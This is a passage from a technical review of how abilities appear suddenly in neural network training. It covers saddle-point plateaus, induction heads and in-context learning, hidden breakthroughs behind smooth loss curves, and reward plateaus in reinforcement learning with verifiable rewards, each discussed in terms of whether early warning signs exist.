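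Gopalani and Hu then copied parts of a finished model into a new one, held those parts fixed, and trained the rest from scratch. The plateau nearly vanished when they supplied the final attention map, which required copying both the embeddings and the attention weights. It remained when they copied the final MLP, or the final embeddings without the attention weights. Attention was therefore the bottleneck, and its gradual improvement during the plateau contributed causally to the ability. The causal evidence for restricted loss is weaker, since it rests mainly on a reconstruction of the finished network. Gopalani and Hu do not explain why attention is so slow to learn, or give a value of their measure at which the loss should drop.

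### Saddle points

One theory attributes such plateaus to saddle points, which are settings of the weights where every slope of the loss is zero, although moving in some direction still lowers it. Training slows greatly near these points. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021) gave this explanation for plateaus in networks without any nonlinear response. When the starting weights are small enough, these networks begin training near a saddle point at zero.

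A minimal example has one weight in each of two layers, *u* and *v*, with the output depending on their product. While both are small,

d*v*/d*t* = *su* and d*u*/d*t* = *sv*

where *s* is the strength of the pattern that links inputs to answers in the data. If both weights start at 0.001, each grows as 0.001 × *e*^(*st*). For *s* = 1, they reach a size of about 1 at *t* = 6.9. Halfway there, each weight has grown 32-fold, to 0.032, but their product is only 0.001. At three-quarters of the time the weights are at 0.18 and the product is still only 0.03. The growth is steady in proportional terms, and nearly all of its effect on the output comes at the end. (In the parity network calculated earlier, where four factors multiply instead of two, the growth is more abrupt still.)

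A second pattern with half the strength would have reached only 0.032 when the first is complete. If the network learns the two independently, the loss drops at about *t* = 6.9, goes flat, and drops again at about 13.8. The network has been learning the second pattern since the beginning.

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, extend the idea to other designs, including attention. They prove that a solution where a narrow network would stop learning is also a stopping point for any wider network of the same type. A network with many attention heads can therefore stall at the best that one head can do, until a second head begins to contribute. In simplified attention layers, one head learns faster than the others because their starting weights differ. In linear networks, the order in which patterns are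 learned depends on their strength in the data.

The theory explains why a flat loss and steady growth can coexist, but it covers less than the experiments do. Zhang and colleagues' argument that training moves from one saddle to the next is partly heuristic, and they develop it for two-layer networks. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists a proof for the whole course of training, especially in deeper networks, as an open problem. The same designs can learn smoothly from larger starting weights. A flat curve also does not establish that the network is at a saddle, since Zhang and colleagues note that the inherited resting points can also be local minima, where training stops making progress.

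### From toy tasks to pretraining

An obvious objection is that these tasks are unusual. Each can be solved by a short algorithm that a researcher can write down, and the grokking experiments train on a small dataset thousands of times. Language models are trained on most of their text about once, and they learn many skills at the same time.

The objection is largely right about grokking itself. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, networks that trained on 30% to 50% of the sums grokked. With 60% or more they generalized immediately, and with 10% or 20% they had not generalized after 40,000 steps. Network size also matters. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) defines a "grokking point" as the smallest size at which all ten random starts show a delay. The objection is weaker for plateaus in general, because the parity networks and the moving-window transformer plateaued even though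 they saw new examples at every step. The point about known algorithms holds for both, since nobody could have defined restricted loss or Ω without knowing the algorithm. Nanda and colleagues say that larger models will need automated analysis or measures that don't depend on the task.

Gopalani and Hu also looked for their warning signs in real language models. In four Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the similarity of hidden states rose from between 0.4 and 0.65 to above 0.9 within a few training steps. In OLMo-2 7B, it was about 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600. This collapse in hidden states therefore occurs outside toy tasks too, but it happens at the very start of pretraining, when a model can do almost nothing. Gopalani and Hu did not connect the end of the collapse to the model gaining any particular ability.

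In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for grokking in ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a training text as memorized once its loss stayed low and close to its final value, and they tested each checkpoint on math, code and two kinds of question answering after light fine-tuning. They found no single point at which the model had memorized most of its data and then improved on most tests, but they did report "local" grokking. They grouped training texts by when the model memorized them and test questions by when its answers became consistently right, then paired groups with similar content. In the math pairs they plot, accuracy jumps well after the training loss levels off. Their grouping weakens this evidence, because questions chosen for becoming right at a certain checkpoint will show a jump there even if the model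 as a whole is improving gradually.

Li and colleagues also propose two internal measures of routing in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model in which each layer passes its input to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. After memorization, different texts took increasingly similar routes through the experts, and each text's route became smoother from layer to layer. Both measures correlated with test accuracy at 0.92 to 0.99 in absolute value. But Li and colleagues used only checkpoints from after accuracy had begun its sustained rise, so the correlations can't show that routing gives advance notice of that rise. This also left few checkpoints. Several of the rank correlations are exactly what four to six checkpoints with one tie would produce, and over so short a series almost any two drifting quantities will correlate. In one domain, even smoothed training loss correlated with accuracy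 at 0.87, rising as accuracy improved.

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, criticize that work for using fine-tuned models and lacking a held-out set, and they built a cleaner test around grammar. Their models had 35 to 130 million parameters and trained for 2,000 steps on web text. Each test item paired a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, such as one with "this sketch" and one with "this sketches", and a model was right if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. They separated pairs whose key phrase appeared word for word in the training text from pairs whose phrase did not.

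Across five grammatical patterns, the 60-million-parameter models reached 80% on the exposed pairs first and on the unexposed pairs 100 to 900 steps later. Random splits of the same sizes generally did not reproduce the lag, but they don't rule out word frequency as an explanation. Phrases that occur in the training text probably contain more common words, which may be easier regardless of memorization. A phrase also counted as exposed if it appeared at any point in the 2,000 steps, even if only after the model had learned the pattern. Muckatira and colleagues acknowledge that the unexposed pairs do not test unseen rules, since the training text contained the same grammar in other sentences.

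These results offer little hope of early warning. Training loss fell smoothly throughout, so it could not be used to predict when the model would learn each pattern. The difference in log-probability between the two sentences, a graded version of the same test, mostly rose at the same time as accuracy rather than before it. The rate of false alarms also can't be estimated, because Muckatira and colleagues excluded 27 of the 67 grammar datasets on which the model never reached 80% accuracy, and later dropped others on which only the unexposed pairs fell short.

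In some cases, one of their internal measures did improve before behavior did. They averaged the difference in activations between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences over the exposed pairs, then checked whether that direction also separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in the unexposed pairs. For irregular past participles it did so from early in training, although accuracy on the unexposed pairs was among the slowest to catch up. For one form of subject-verb agreement, the separation stayed close to chance even though the model learned the pattern.

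## In-context learning and other abilities that form during language-model pretraining

A language model learns grammar and many other skills while its training loss falls smoothly. Most of these skills produce no visible change in the loss curve. In-context learning is an exception, and it has become the standard example of a sudden change during pretraining.

In-context learning means using earlier text to predict later text better, without changing the weights. A model given three English words, each followed by its French translation, may translate a fourth. More generally, a model predicts words halfway down a page better than words in the first line, because it can use the names and phrases that appeared earlier in the text.

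### How a model continues a repeated pattern

Consider the sequence A B C A B ?, in which each letter stands for an arbitrary token. C is a reasonable guess, since C followed B last time. A single attention head can find the earlier B by comparing it with the current one, but the answer is one place further on. Two heads in different layers can solve the problem together:

1. At every position, a previous-token head in an earlier layer attends to the token just before and adds a record of it to the activations. The C now carries the information "comes after B". Both Bs carry "comes after A", and the second A carries "comes after C".
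2. At the last B, an induction head in a later layer compares the current token with these records. Only the C matches, so the head attends to the C.
3. The induction head copies what it finds there to the output, which raises the logit of C.

The same steps work for tokens that never occurred together in training, so the two heads carry out a general procedure rather than recalling common phrases. Neither head is much use without the other, and this kind of dependence can produce a plateau.

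### A jump between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 40 layers and about 13 billion parameters. It measured in-context learning as the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts. The result is negative when later tokens are easier to predict, and a larger drop in loss means more in-context learning. A drop of 0.4 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms) means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

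Early in training, the gap was below 0.15 nats. It then grew to about 0.4 in a narrow window, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and stayed there for the rest of training. For the large models, this window came only 1% to 2% of the way through training. The final gap was nearly the same for models of all sizes with at least two layers.

Induction heads appeared in the same window. Olsson and colleagues identified them by running each model on a repeated sequence of random tokens and checking which heads attended to the token that should come next. The total loss also fell faster for a short time, which left a small bump in an otherwise steadily flattening curve. One-layer models, which cannot feed one head's output into another, formed no induction heads, showed no bump and gained little in-context learning.

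This improvement also made some predictions worse. In the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, models became much better at completing a later mention of "the Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

The flat score after the window is also hard to interpret, because both of the losses it compares are still falling. Loss on the 500th token must fall as far as loss on the 50th to keep the gap at 0.4. Olsson and colleagues point out that new mechanisms may be contributing to in-context learning throughout this apparent plateau.

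### Causes and coincidences

Induction heads and in-context learning could appear together because they share a cause. Models may learn at this point a general ability to chain components across layers, which would make induction heads and many other mechanisms possible.

To test the connection, Olsson and colleagues made induction heads easier to form. In an attention head, each earlier token has a key, a list of numbers that the head compares with the current token. The researchers let every head blend each token's key with the key of the token before it:

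new key at position *j* = *s* × key at *j* + (1 − *s*) × key at *j* − 1

The value of *s* lies between 0 and 1, and each head learns its own. With this "smeared key", one head can match on the preceding token without help from another layer. After this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. This is good evidence that the need to coordinate two layers caused the delay, though the change might also have helped other mechanisms.

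Olsson and colleagues got more direct evidence by deleting induction heads from trained models. In small attention-only models, this removed almost all in-context learning. In small models that also had MLP layers, it reduced in-context learning too, but interactions between the attention and MLP layers make it harder to tell how much the heads contribute.

They had no deletion results for the full-scale models, so the argument for those models rests mainly on timing, and each run had only about 15 checkpoints. They did find heads in the 40-layer model that copied random sequences and also matched more abstract patterns. One attended to the corresponding words in earlier translations of a sentence. Another placed about 65% of its attention on the correct earlier examples in an invented classification task.

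*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the effect of deleting induction heads from somewhat larger models. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance at predicting artificial token sequences, while a model with 3 billion did far worse than before but stayed above chance. Deleting the same number of other heads had little effect. Induction heads are therefore necessary for at least one kind of in-context learning in models of this size, but the test doesn't show how much they contribute on ordinary text.

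Not all induction circuits depend on a previous-token head. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of another mechanism in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. In this mechanism, one head finds the earlier copy of the current token and passes on its position, and a later head attends to the position after it. Someone who looks only for previous-token heads would miss circuits that work this way.

### Why the change is sudden

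Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied the sudden formation of induction heads in a two-layer transformer small enough to manipulate throughout training. Each input contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a query image from the same class as one of them. The labels changed at random from one input to the next, so the network could find the correct label only from the context. Accuracy first plateaued at 50%, when the network had learned to choose one of the two labels shown but could not tell which was correct. It then rose to 99.99%.

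The finished network had several induction heads that largely duplicated one another. Accuracy was about 98% both with only the strongest second-layer head left on and with only that head turned off. Turning off any other single head made almost no difference. Turning off heads one at a time can therefore make an important mechanism look irrelevant.

Networks with only one second-layer head also plateaued and then improved suddenly, though later, so having several heads does not explain the jump. To look for the cause inside a single circuit, Singh and colleagues fixed some of its computations in their finished form from the start of training, a method they call clamping, and let the network learn the rest. The loss fell smoothly when the network only had to learn to copy the label to the output, and almost smoothly when it only had to learn to match the query to the right example. When it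 had to learn both, the loss again dropped suddenly. Learning took about 75,000 steps in that case, compared with 200,000 when the network also had to learn the previous-token part.

They concluded that these three parts combine multiplicatively, like the block sums in the PolyNet that learned parity, so performance improves little until all three are well developed.

The separate parts also explained changes in the timing of the jump. Using more image classes delayed the jump by slowing only the matching part, and using more labels delayed it by slowing only the copying part. Because each part trains much faster alone than the whole circuit, Singh and colleagues suggest that short experiments on the parts could help predict how a change of data will affect a full run. Researchers can run such experiments only if they already know the circuit.

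A precursor can itself arrive abruptly. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, developed a theory of how one attention head learns to copy the preceding token as the amount of training data grows. Standard attention uses a function called softmax to make the attention weights positive and add up to 1. With softmax, the best-supported attention pattern switched suddenly, in their example at about 300 training sequences. With linear attention, which omits this function, the head began by attending to all tokens equally and then shifted gradually toward the right one. Networks trained in the usual way confirmed the difference. The theory covers a one-layer network trained directly on copying, so it may not describe pretraining, but it gives a reason to doubt that previous-token heads always form gradually. (Their use in forecasting comes later.)

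The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens also varies. According to *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), induction heads form later when contexts are longer. Chan and colleagues found earlier that in-context learning depends on features of the data, such as whether the same items appear in clusters.

In-context learning can also emerge and then disappear as training continues, as it did in a 2023 study. In a follow-up, Singh and colleagues, some of whom worked on that study, suggest that this may happen when a task has several possible solutions that compete. An evaluator who tested only the final checkpoint would wrongly conclude that such a model had never had the ability.

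### How sudden steps add up to a smooth curve

Induction heads improve predictions on so many tokens that the average loss changes visibly when they form. Rarer skills help with too few tokens to change it visibly. A simple calculation shows how a model could learn every skill suddenly and still have a smooth loss curve.

In a simplified example, every token requires exactly one skill and adds 1 nat of extra loss until the model has that skill. A share 1/(*k*(*k*+1)) of tokens require skill *k*, so half require the most common skill, a sixth require the second and a twelfth require the third. The model learns each skill instantly, after training on 1,000 tokens that require it. Once it has *n* skills, the average extra loss is 1/(*n*+1) nats.

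| Skill | Share of tokens that need it | Training tokens before the model learns it | Average extra loss before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2,000 | 1.000 → 0.500 |
| 2 | 16.7% | 6,000 | 0.500 → 0.333 |
| 10 | 0.91% | 110,000 | 0.100 → 0.091 |
| 100 | 0.0099% | 10.1 million | 0.0100 → 0.0099 |

The early steps are easy to see, but later ones are so small and frequent that they merge into a smooth curve, with extra loss of roughly √(1,000/*t*) after *t* training tokens. For a token that needs skill 100, though, the loss drops from 1 to 0 all at once. Loss on a test of only such tokens would stay flat for 10.1 million training tokens and then drop suddenly, and this change would not be visible in the average loss.

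This is a toy version of the quantization model, which takes its name from work by Michaud and colleagues on how performance changes with scale. According to *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025), Michaud and colleagues found that some real tokens depend on several skills and therefore improve in several jumps, an effect they called polygenic. A smooth loss curve doesn't confirm the model, since gradual learning would produce one too.

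### Splitting the loss by example and direction

A researcher could look for hidden steps by grouping tokens whose losses fall at the same time. This doesn't require choosing a skill in advance, but it works poorly when predicting a single token takes several skills. Kangaslahti and colleagues therefore also split the loss by the direction in which the weights are moving. They call their method Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA).

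They begin by choosing directions in the space of all possible weights. At intervals during training, they calculate where the loss curves most sharply and add new directions at right angles to those they already have. For each token and each direction, they then estimate how much of the change in loss between two checkpoints came from movement in that direction:

contribution ≈ (slope of the token's loss in that direction) × (distance the weights moved) + a correction for curvature

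Suppose the weights move 0.1 in one direction, where a token's loss has a slope of −3, and 0.2 in another, where the slope is +1.5. Ignoring curvature, the two moves contribute −0.3 and +0.3 to the token's loss, which stays the same even though both changes are substantial.

Adding up a token's contributions in one direction over time gives a separate curve for that direction. Kangaslahti and colleagues discard directions in which the average loss rises over training. Within each remaining direction, they also drop the tokens whose loss rises, typically about half of all tokens. A clustering algorithm then groups tokens with similar curves.

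POLCA was tested on a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. The skills it learned included producing each digit of the answer and carrying a 1 from the column to the right. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves largely separated the digit positions but failed to isolate carrying. Only 51% of tokens in the best cluster involved a carry, which is close to the roughly 50% of random sums that carry into a given column. In POLCA's best cluster, 97% of tokens involved a carry. The ordinary loss had leveled off by about step 1,000, and none of the clusters based on it had their sharpest turn after that point, compared with 36% of POLCA's clusters.

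A second model, with 40 million parameters, was trained on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions that remained after filtering, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. One cluster contained the words "to" and "from" after the opening clause of a sentence. In another direction, noun phrases that rename the noun before them moved the opposite way from similar-looking phrases in lists. For some clusters, the loss along a particular direction dropped suddenly while the ordinary loss on the same tokens fell smoothly.

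These results make hidden steps more plausible, but they have weaknesses. The 97% comes from the best of many clusters, and the researchers refined the English labels by hand after seeing the examples. Their formula for a breakthrough finds the point where a curve bends most sharply, and every curve has such a point, even if the bend is slight. A drop in one direction may not improve the model's answers, because movement in other directions may cancel it. The method also requires frequent checkpoints and curvature calculations that take a lot of compute, and it draws its directions from the whole run, so it is better suited to explaining a finished run than to monitoring a new one.

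### Syntactic attention before grammatical accuracy

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues studied BERT, an older type of language model that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. Some of its attention heads specialize in grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. To measure this syntactic attention, the researchers picked the best head for each type of relation and counted how often its strongest attention linked a word to its correct grammatical partner.

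In three training runs, this score rose sharply within a short window. Accuracy on BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs of acceptable and unacceptable sentences, began to rise steeply afterwards. Both changes took place during a sharp fall in total loss that lasted 20,000 to 30,000 steps. The internal score therefore gave earlier warning than BLiMP, but anyone watching the loss would already have seen a change. The rise in BLiMP performance was still abrupt when Chen and colleagues graded each pair by relative probability.

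They then changed the training loss to reward or penalize attention between grammatically related words. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three runs were:

| Syntactic attention | Loss on hidden words | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalized throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalized for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

The penalty lowered grammatical accuracy, which suggests that syntactic attention helps to produce it. But the penalty also made the model worse at predicting words in general, and grammatical accuracy was still 67%, well above the 50% expected from guessing. Chen and colleagues call this attention necessary for complex grammar, but accept that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of it. Their timing experiment gives better evidence, because when they shifted the start of syntactic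 attention by temporarily suppressing it, grammatical accuracy still rose after this attention began.

The amount of syntactic attention poorly predicts a model's grammatical accuracy. Rewarding it did not raise accuracy, and the two were uncorrelated across 25 separately trained BERT models.

The model with the permanent penalty is also a real example of averaging hiding sudden gains. Its ability to use surrounding text improved in separate bursts, first for the longest stretches of text, then for shorter ones, while its overall loss declined smoothly.

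### Recall circuits before facts

In the BERT experiment, the loss was already falling when the internal structure appeared. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found structure forming while the loss on the relevant tokens was flat. They trained a transformer with 44 million parameters on invented biographies of 64,000 people, each with six facts such as a birthplace and an employer. They then tested it on the same people, using sentence templates it had not seen used for that person, so it could not succeed by remembering whole sentences.

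The model quickly learned which answers were possible. Its loss then plateaued at exactly the value expected from a model with no information about individuals. For a university major, drawn at random from 100 options, this value is ln 100, or about 4.6. The model began to connect facts with names only later.

To see what was happening during the plateau, Zucchet and colleagues saved checkpoints from one run and then restarted training from the same initial weights. Throughout the new run, they replaced the model's attention weights with those a saved checkpoint produced on the same text. Attention from later checkpoints generally made learning faster, and most of this improvement came from checkpoints saved during the plateau. With attention from checkpoints saved after the plateau, the new run had no plateau. Gopalani and Hu got a similar result when they transplanted attention into their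 moving-window model, but the task Zucchet and colleagues used is much closer to what language models do.

However, attention from steps 500 and 1,000 was worse than attention from an untrained model. At that stage, the model attended mainly to the words that indicate the type of fact, such as "holds a degree in", and little to the person's name. Attention to names then rose throughout the plateau. A monitor tracking attention to names would at first have shown a decline, even as the loss was improving.

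The attention circuit may not fully explain the plateau. The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people, which suggests that the model also needs several examples about the same person before it can learn that the facts belong to that person. In the standard run, each person appeared about 32 times in total. Plateaus were shorter when some people appeared much more often than others, and their length depended more on the data than on the size of the model. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that some abilities that seem to emerge with model size may emerge because larger models train for longer.

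When the plateau ended, the model also started making confident wrong predictions about people who were not in its training data. A test on those people would have shown performance getting worse just as the model gained knowledge of the people in its training data.

### Finished runs and known outcomes

All of these studies used few training runs. Olsson and colleagues trained each model once. Zucchet and colleagues repeated their main learning curves with five random starts but used one for most other experiments, including the attention replacement. These results can show that a precursor came first in a particular run, but they give little idea of how much its lead time varies from run to run.

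The spacing of checkpoints is another limit, because two changes between the same pair of checkpoints look simultaneous. Chen and colleagues could not tell whether the ordinary BERT model learned to use short and long stretches of text at the same time or in quick succession. Zucchet and colleagues could see the early decline in attention to names because they saved a checkpoint every 125 steps at the start of training.

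More runs and checkpoints would not remove the problem of hindsight. Researchers looked for induction heads, syntactic attention and recall circuits because they already knew from finished models what these structures do. Interventions can show that a structure contributes to an ability, but not how often the structure forms without the ability following. The one-layer models of Olsson and colleagues can't show this either, because they formed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

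## Reward plateaus in reinforcement learning

In pretraining, every token of text gives a model some feedback. Developers then use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to improve the model at tasks such as math and programming, but RLVR gives much less feedback. The model attempts a problem, and a program returns 1 if the attempt is right and 0 if it is wrong. If every attempt fails, the reward curve is flat at zero, and the model may be learning nothing.

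### When every attempt fails

A common method called GRPO samples a group of attempts at the same problem and compares them. Each attempt's advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

where *r*ᵢ is its reward. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If one of 16 attempts succeeds, it has an advantage of about +3.9 and each failure has about −0.26. If none succeeds, every reward equals the mean, all the advantages are zero, and the problem has no effect on the weights. The same is true if all 16 succeed.

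The reward is also a coarse measure. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) points out that with eight attempts per problem, training can measure a success rate only in steps of one-eighth. An improvement from one success in a million attempts to one in ten thousand would almost never change the reward.

Rare successes can still produce a long plateau. Suppose that each success raises the model's odds of succeeding again by a small fixed proportion. Successes occur in proportion to the success rate *p*, so while *p* is small,

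d*p*/d*t* = *cp*², and therefore 1/*p* = 1/*p*₀ − *ct*

where *p*₀ is the starting rate and *c* is a constant. If *p* starts at 0.1%, it reaches only 0.2% halfway to the point where the formula blows up, 1% at 90% of the time and 10% at 99%. Real training is messier, but the example shows how steady learning from rare successes can look like a sudden discovery.

The training schedule causes some reward plateaus. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a run in which accuracy leveled off because the schedule had been shrinking the step size. With a constant step size, another 2,000 training steps raised accuracy from 30% to 41% under lenient grading.

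### The DELTA experiment

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, built a benchmark called DELTA to test whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems it never solves beforehand. Their main example comes from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the colored tape they carry. The researchers turned the game into a small programming language that no model could have seen in pretraining. In the HAS family of problems, a program must accept robots whose tape contains a given pattern, such as green-green-red-blue-blue, and reject the rest.

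The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct (4 billion parameters), solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts at each. Sun and colleagues then trained it on 742 other HAS problems, with 16 attempts at each of 48 problems per step.

Training stagnated with a binary reward, which was 1 for a program that passed every test case and 0 otherwise. A second approach rewarded the share of test cases passed. This per-test pass rate rose but leveled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs fully correct. A third approach used the per-test reward as a warm-up, then switched to the binary reward. The full-pass rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then climbed rapidly to nearly 100%. The finished model solved all the test problems.

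Sun and colleagues call this jump grokking, although here reward jumps on the training problems, whereas the small networks that grokked had already memorized their training examples. They attribute the plateau mainly to how rarely the model succeeded. In support of this, the jump came earlier when they saved successful attempts and reused them the next time the same problem came up, although the model then converged more slowly.

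The pattern also appeared in Nemotron-14B on HAS problems. In another test, Qwen3-4B-Instruct had to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. It could already solve a few of these problems, so binary reward was enough for it to learn. Its full-pass rate jumped to about 70% near step 200.

### What partial credit foretold

On the HAS problems, the per-test pass rate rose hundreds of steps before the model could reliably write correct programs. But it had already leveled off when the long plateau began, so it could not be used to predict when the jump would come. The warm-up also trained the model to increase this rate and helped cause the later success, so the experiment doesn't show that the rate would have given a warning in a run that didn't train on it.

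There was also a false alarm on PREPEND, a harder Manufactoria family. The per-test pass rate rose modestly and leveled off, but the model never wrote a fully correct program during the run. Even a useless program can earn partial credit. In HAS, for example, a program that rejected every robot would pass all the test cases whose tape lacked the pattern.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports an even wider gap. After researchers deliberately trained a model away from the correct answers, a reward for intermediate reasoning steps climbed to about 0.6 while exact-match accuracy stayed at 0%. On a different task where a binary reward had failed, partial credit raised the exact-match rate from about 0.5% to nearly 50%. A rise in partial credit preceded success in only some of these cases, which are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

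One way to assign partial credit is to estimate the value of an unfinished attempt by sampling continuations and counting how many succeed. If none succeed, the attempt gets no credit. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), two methods of this kind received no reward on a hard task and never solved it, even after about five times as much training as simpler methods. Test cases avoid this problem because they check parts of the behavior independently. For reasoning tasks, *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) proposes rewarding an attempt for the points of a reference solution it reaches, which requires already having a solution.

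### How easy problems prepare a model for hard ones

Training sets usually mix easy and hard problems, and progress on the easy ones can carry over to the hard ones. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) developed a mathematical theory of this process in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*. In their task, a small transformer receives a starting state and a list of *L* operations to apply in order, and it gets a reward of 1 only if the final state is right. It can already apply a single operation almost perfectly, but its attention has to learn which operation comes next, a skill that is the same for short and long problems.

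Let Δ be the probability of the correct next state minus the probability of an unrelated one. Once the model rarely confuses the operations in the list, and ignoring lucky guesses,

success rate ≈ Δᴸ

learning signal ∝ Δᴸ(1 − Δ)

A simplified example uses the same Δ for every length. (In the theory, Δ is lower for longer problems, because attention is spread over more operations.)

| Δ | 5-step problems solved | 45-step problems solved | 500-step problems solved |
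|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.9% | almost none |
| 0.99 | 95% | 64% | 0.7% |
| 0.999 | 99.5% | 96% | 61% |

Long problems contribute almost no learning signal until Δ is close to 1. Short problems still contribute some after their score levels off, because 1 − Δ is small but not zero, and this signal keeps sharpening the attention that long problems need. In the last two rows, the curve for 5-step problems looks flat, and the improvement is easier to see in the error rate, which falls from 5% to 0.5%. Over the same period, the success rate on 500-step problems rises from under 1% to 61%.

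Whether the longer problems go through an extended plateau depends on *R*, the ratio between one problem length and the next. Improvement shifts to the longer problems roughly when their Δᴸ matches the 1 − Δ of the shorter ones. If *R* is moderate, this happens while the model still makes enough mistakes on the shorter problems to learn quickly from them. The model then improves on both at once, which Huang and colleagues call a relay. If *R* is very large, the model must first become nearly perfect on the shorter problems, and by then they provide very little signal.

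The theorem measures the plateau from 99% success at one length to 1% success at the next. For very large *R*, up to logarithmic factors, its length in steps is

(*L*ₘₐₓ / η) × *d*^(*C*−1)

where *L*ₘₐₓ is the greatest length, η is the step size, *d* is the number of possible states and *C* is a constant that reflects how sharply the model applies single operations. For moderate *R*, the exponent of *d* is lower by at least *C*²/(*C*+*R*). With *C* = 4 and *R* = 2, for instance, it falls from 3 to about 0.33. In both cases, the rise from 1% to 99% is fast.

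Huang and colleagues tested the idea on real language models by training them to multiply whole numbers. When Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained only on five-digit numbers, it got no answers right in 1,000 steps. When it trained on a mixture of every length from three to nine digits, it learned the lengths in order, each soon after the one before. When the mixture had only three, six and nine digits, accuracy plateaued for a long time before improving on six digits, and stayed at zero on nine digits throughout. The gaps between lengths clearly matter, but the nine-digit result doesn't confirm that a jump eventually comes. They saw the same contrast in a 4-billion-parameter model.

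The theory suggests that success on problems slightly easier than the ones of concern is a practical warning sign. But the theory varies only problem length, and hard problems often require skills that easier ones do not. In DELTA, Sun and colleagues replaced the warm-up with two intermediate families of similar difficulty. Training on REGEX problems, which also involve finding patterns in the tape, led to near-mastery of HAS, but training on COMPR problems, which treat the tape as a binary number, did not. An evaluator would therefore need to know which easier problems use the same skill as the hard ones.

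### Sharpening or discovery

If reinforcement learning only makes a model's existing successes more frequent, evaluators could look for those successes before training, usually by measuring pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. But if reinforcement learning can create abilities that don't appear even in many samples taken before training, a low pass@k at that stage would give false reassurance.

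Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning sharpens abilities the base model already has. Trained models beat their base models on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when both were given many attempts, across math, programming and visual reasoning. In one run, success on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, while success within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. The base models could also solve nearly all the problems that their trained versions could.

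Lucky guesses could inflate these results, since a model may reach the right number by bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore checked the base model's reasoning by hand on 25 grade-school math questions that it rarely answered correctly, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The programming results are also hard to explain by luck, because a program has to pass every test. They have less evidence that the base model was already likely to produce the trained models' reasoning, because that evidence comes from only two problems.

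DELTA appears to contradict this, but the two studies measured different things. Benchmark averages consist mostly of problems that the base model sometimes solves, so the few it never solves have little effect on the average. The HAS result also depended on test-case rewards, so it doesn't show that binary rewards alone could have produced the ability. A score of zero at pass@128 is limited evidence that the base model lacked the ability, because it covers 12,800 attempts across the test set, and the training run made that many in 17 steps.

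Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, provide better evidence for discovery, using only binary rewards. They pretrained a small transformer to rewrite strings of symbols one rule at a time, then rewarded it for reducing a string to a target symbol. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took more than the 256 tokens allowed. The base model solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems in these groups within 16 attempts by combining several rules into one valid step. The training mixture excluded the hardest groups but included easier ones, some of which the base model could solve.

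Qwen3-4B showed a similar result when trained to simplify logic circuits. After training, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each of four difficulty levels, with up to 16 attempts per problem. Before training, it rarely solved such problems even in 1,024 attempts. However, the problems were hard partly because the token limit left too little room to write out the ordinary solution, which makes the result less dramatic.

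Much of the disagreement is over what "contains" means. A language model gives some probability to almost any sequence of tokens, so a correct solution is rarely impossible. To warn of a capability gain before it appears, evaluators need to know whether they can find the correct solutions that training will reinforce within a practical number of samples.

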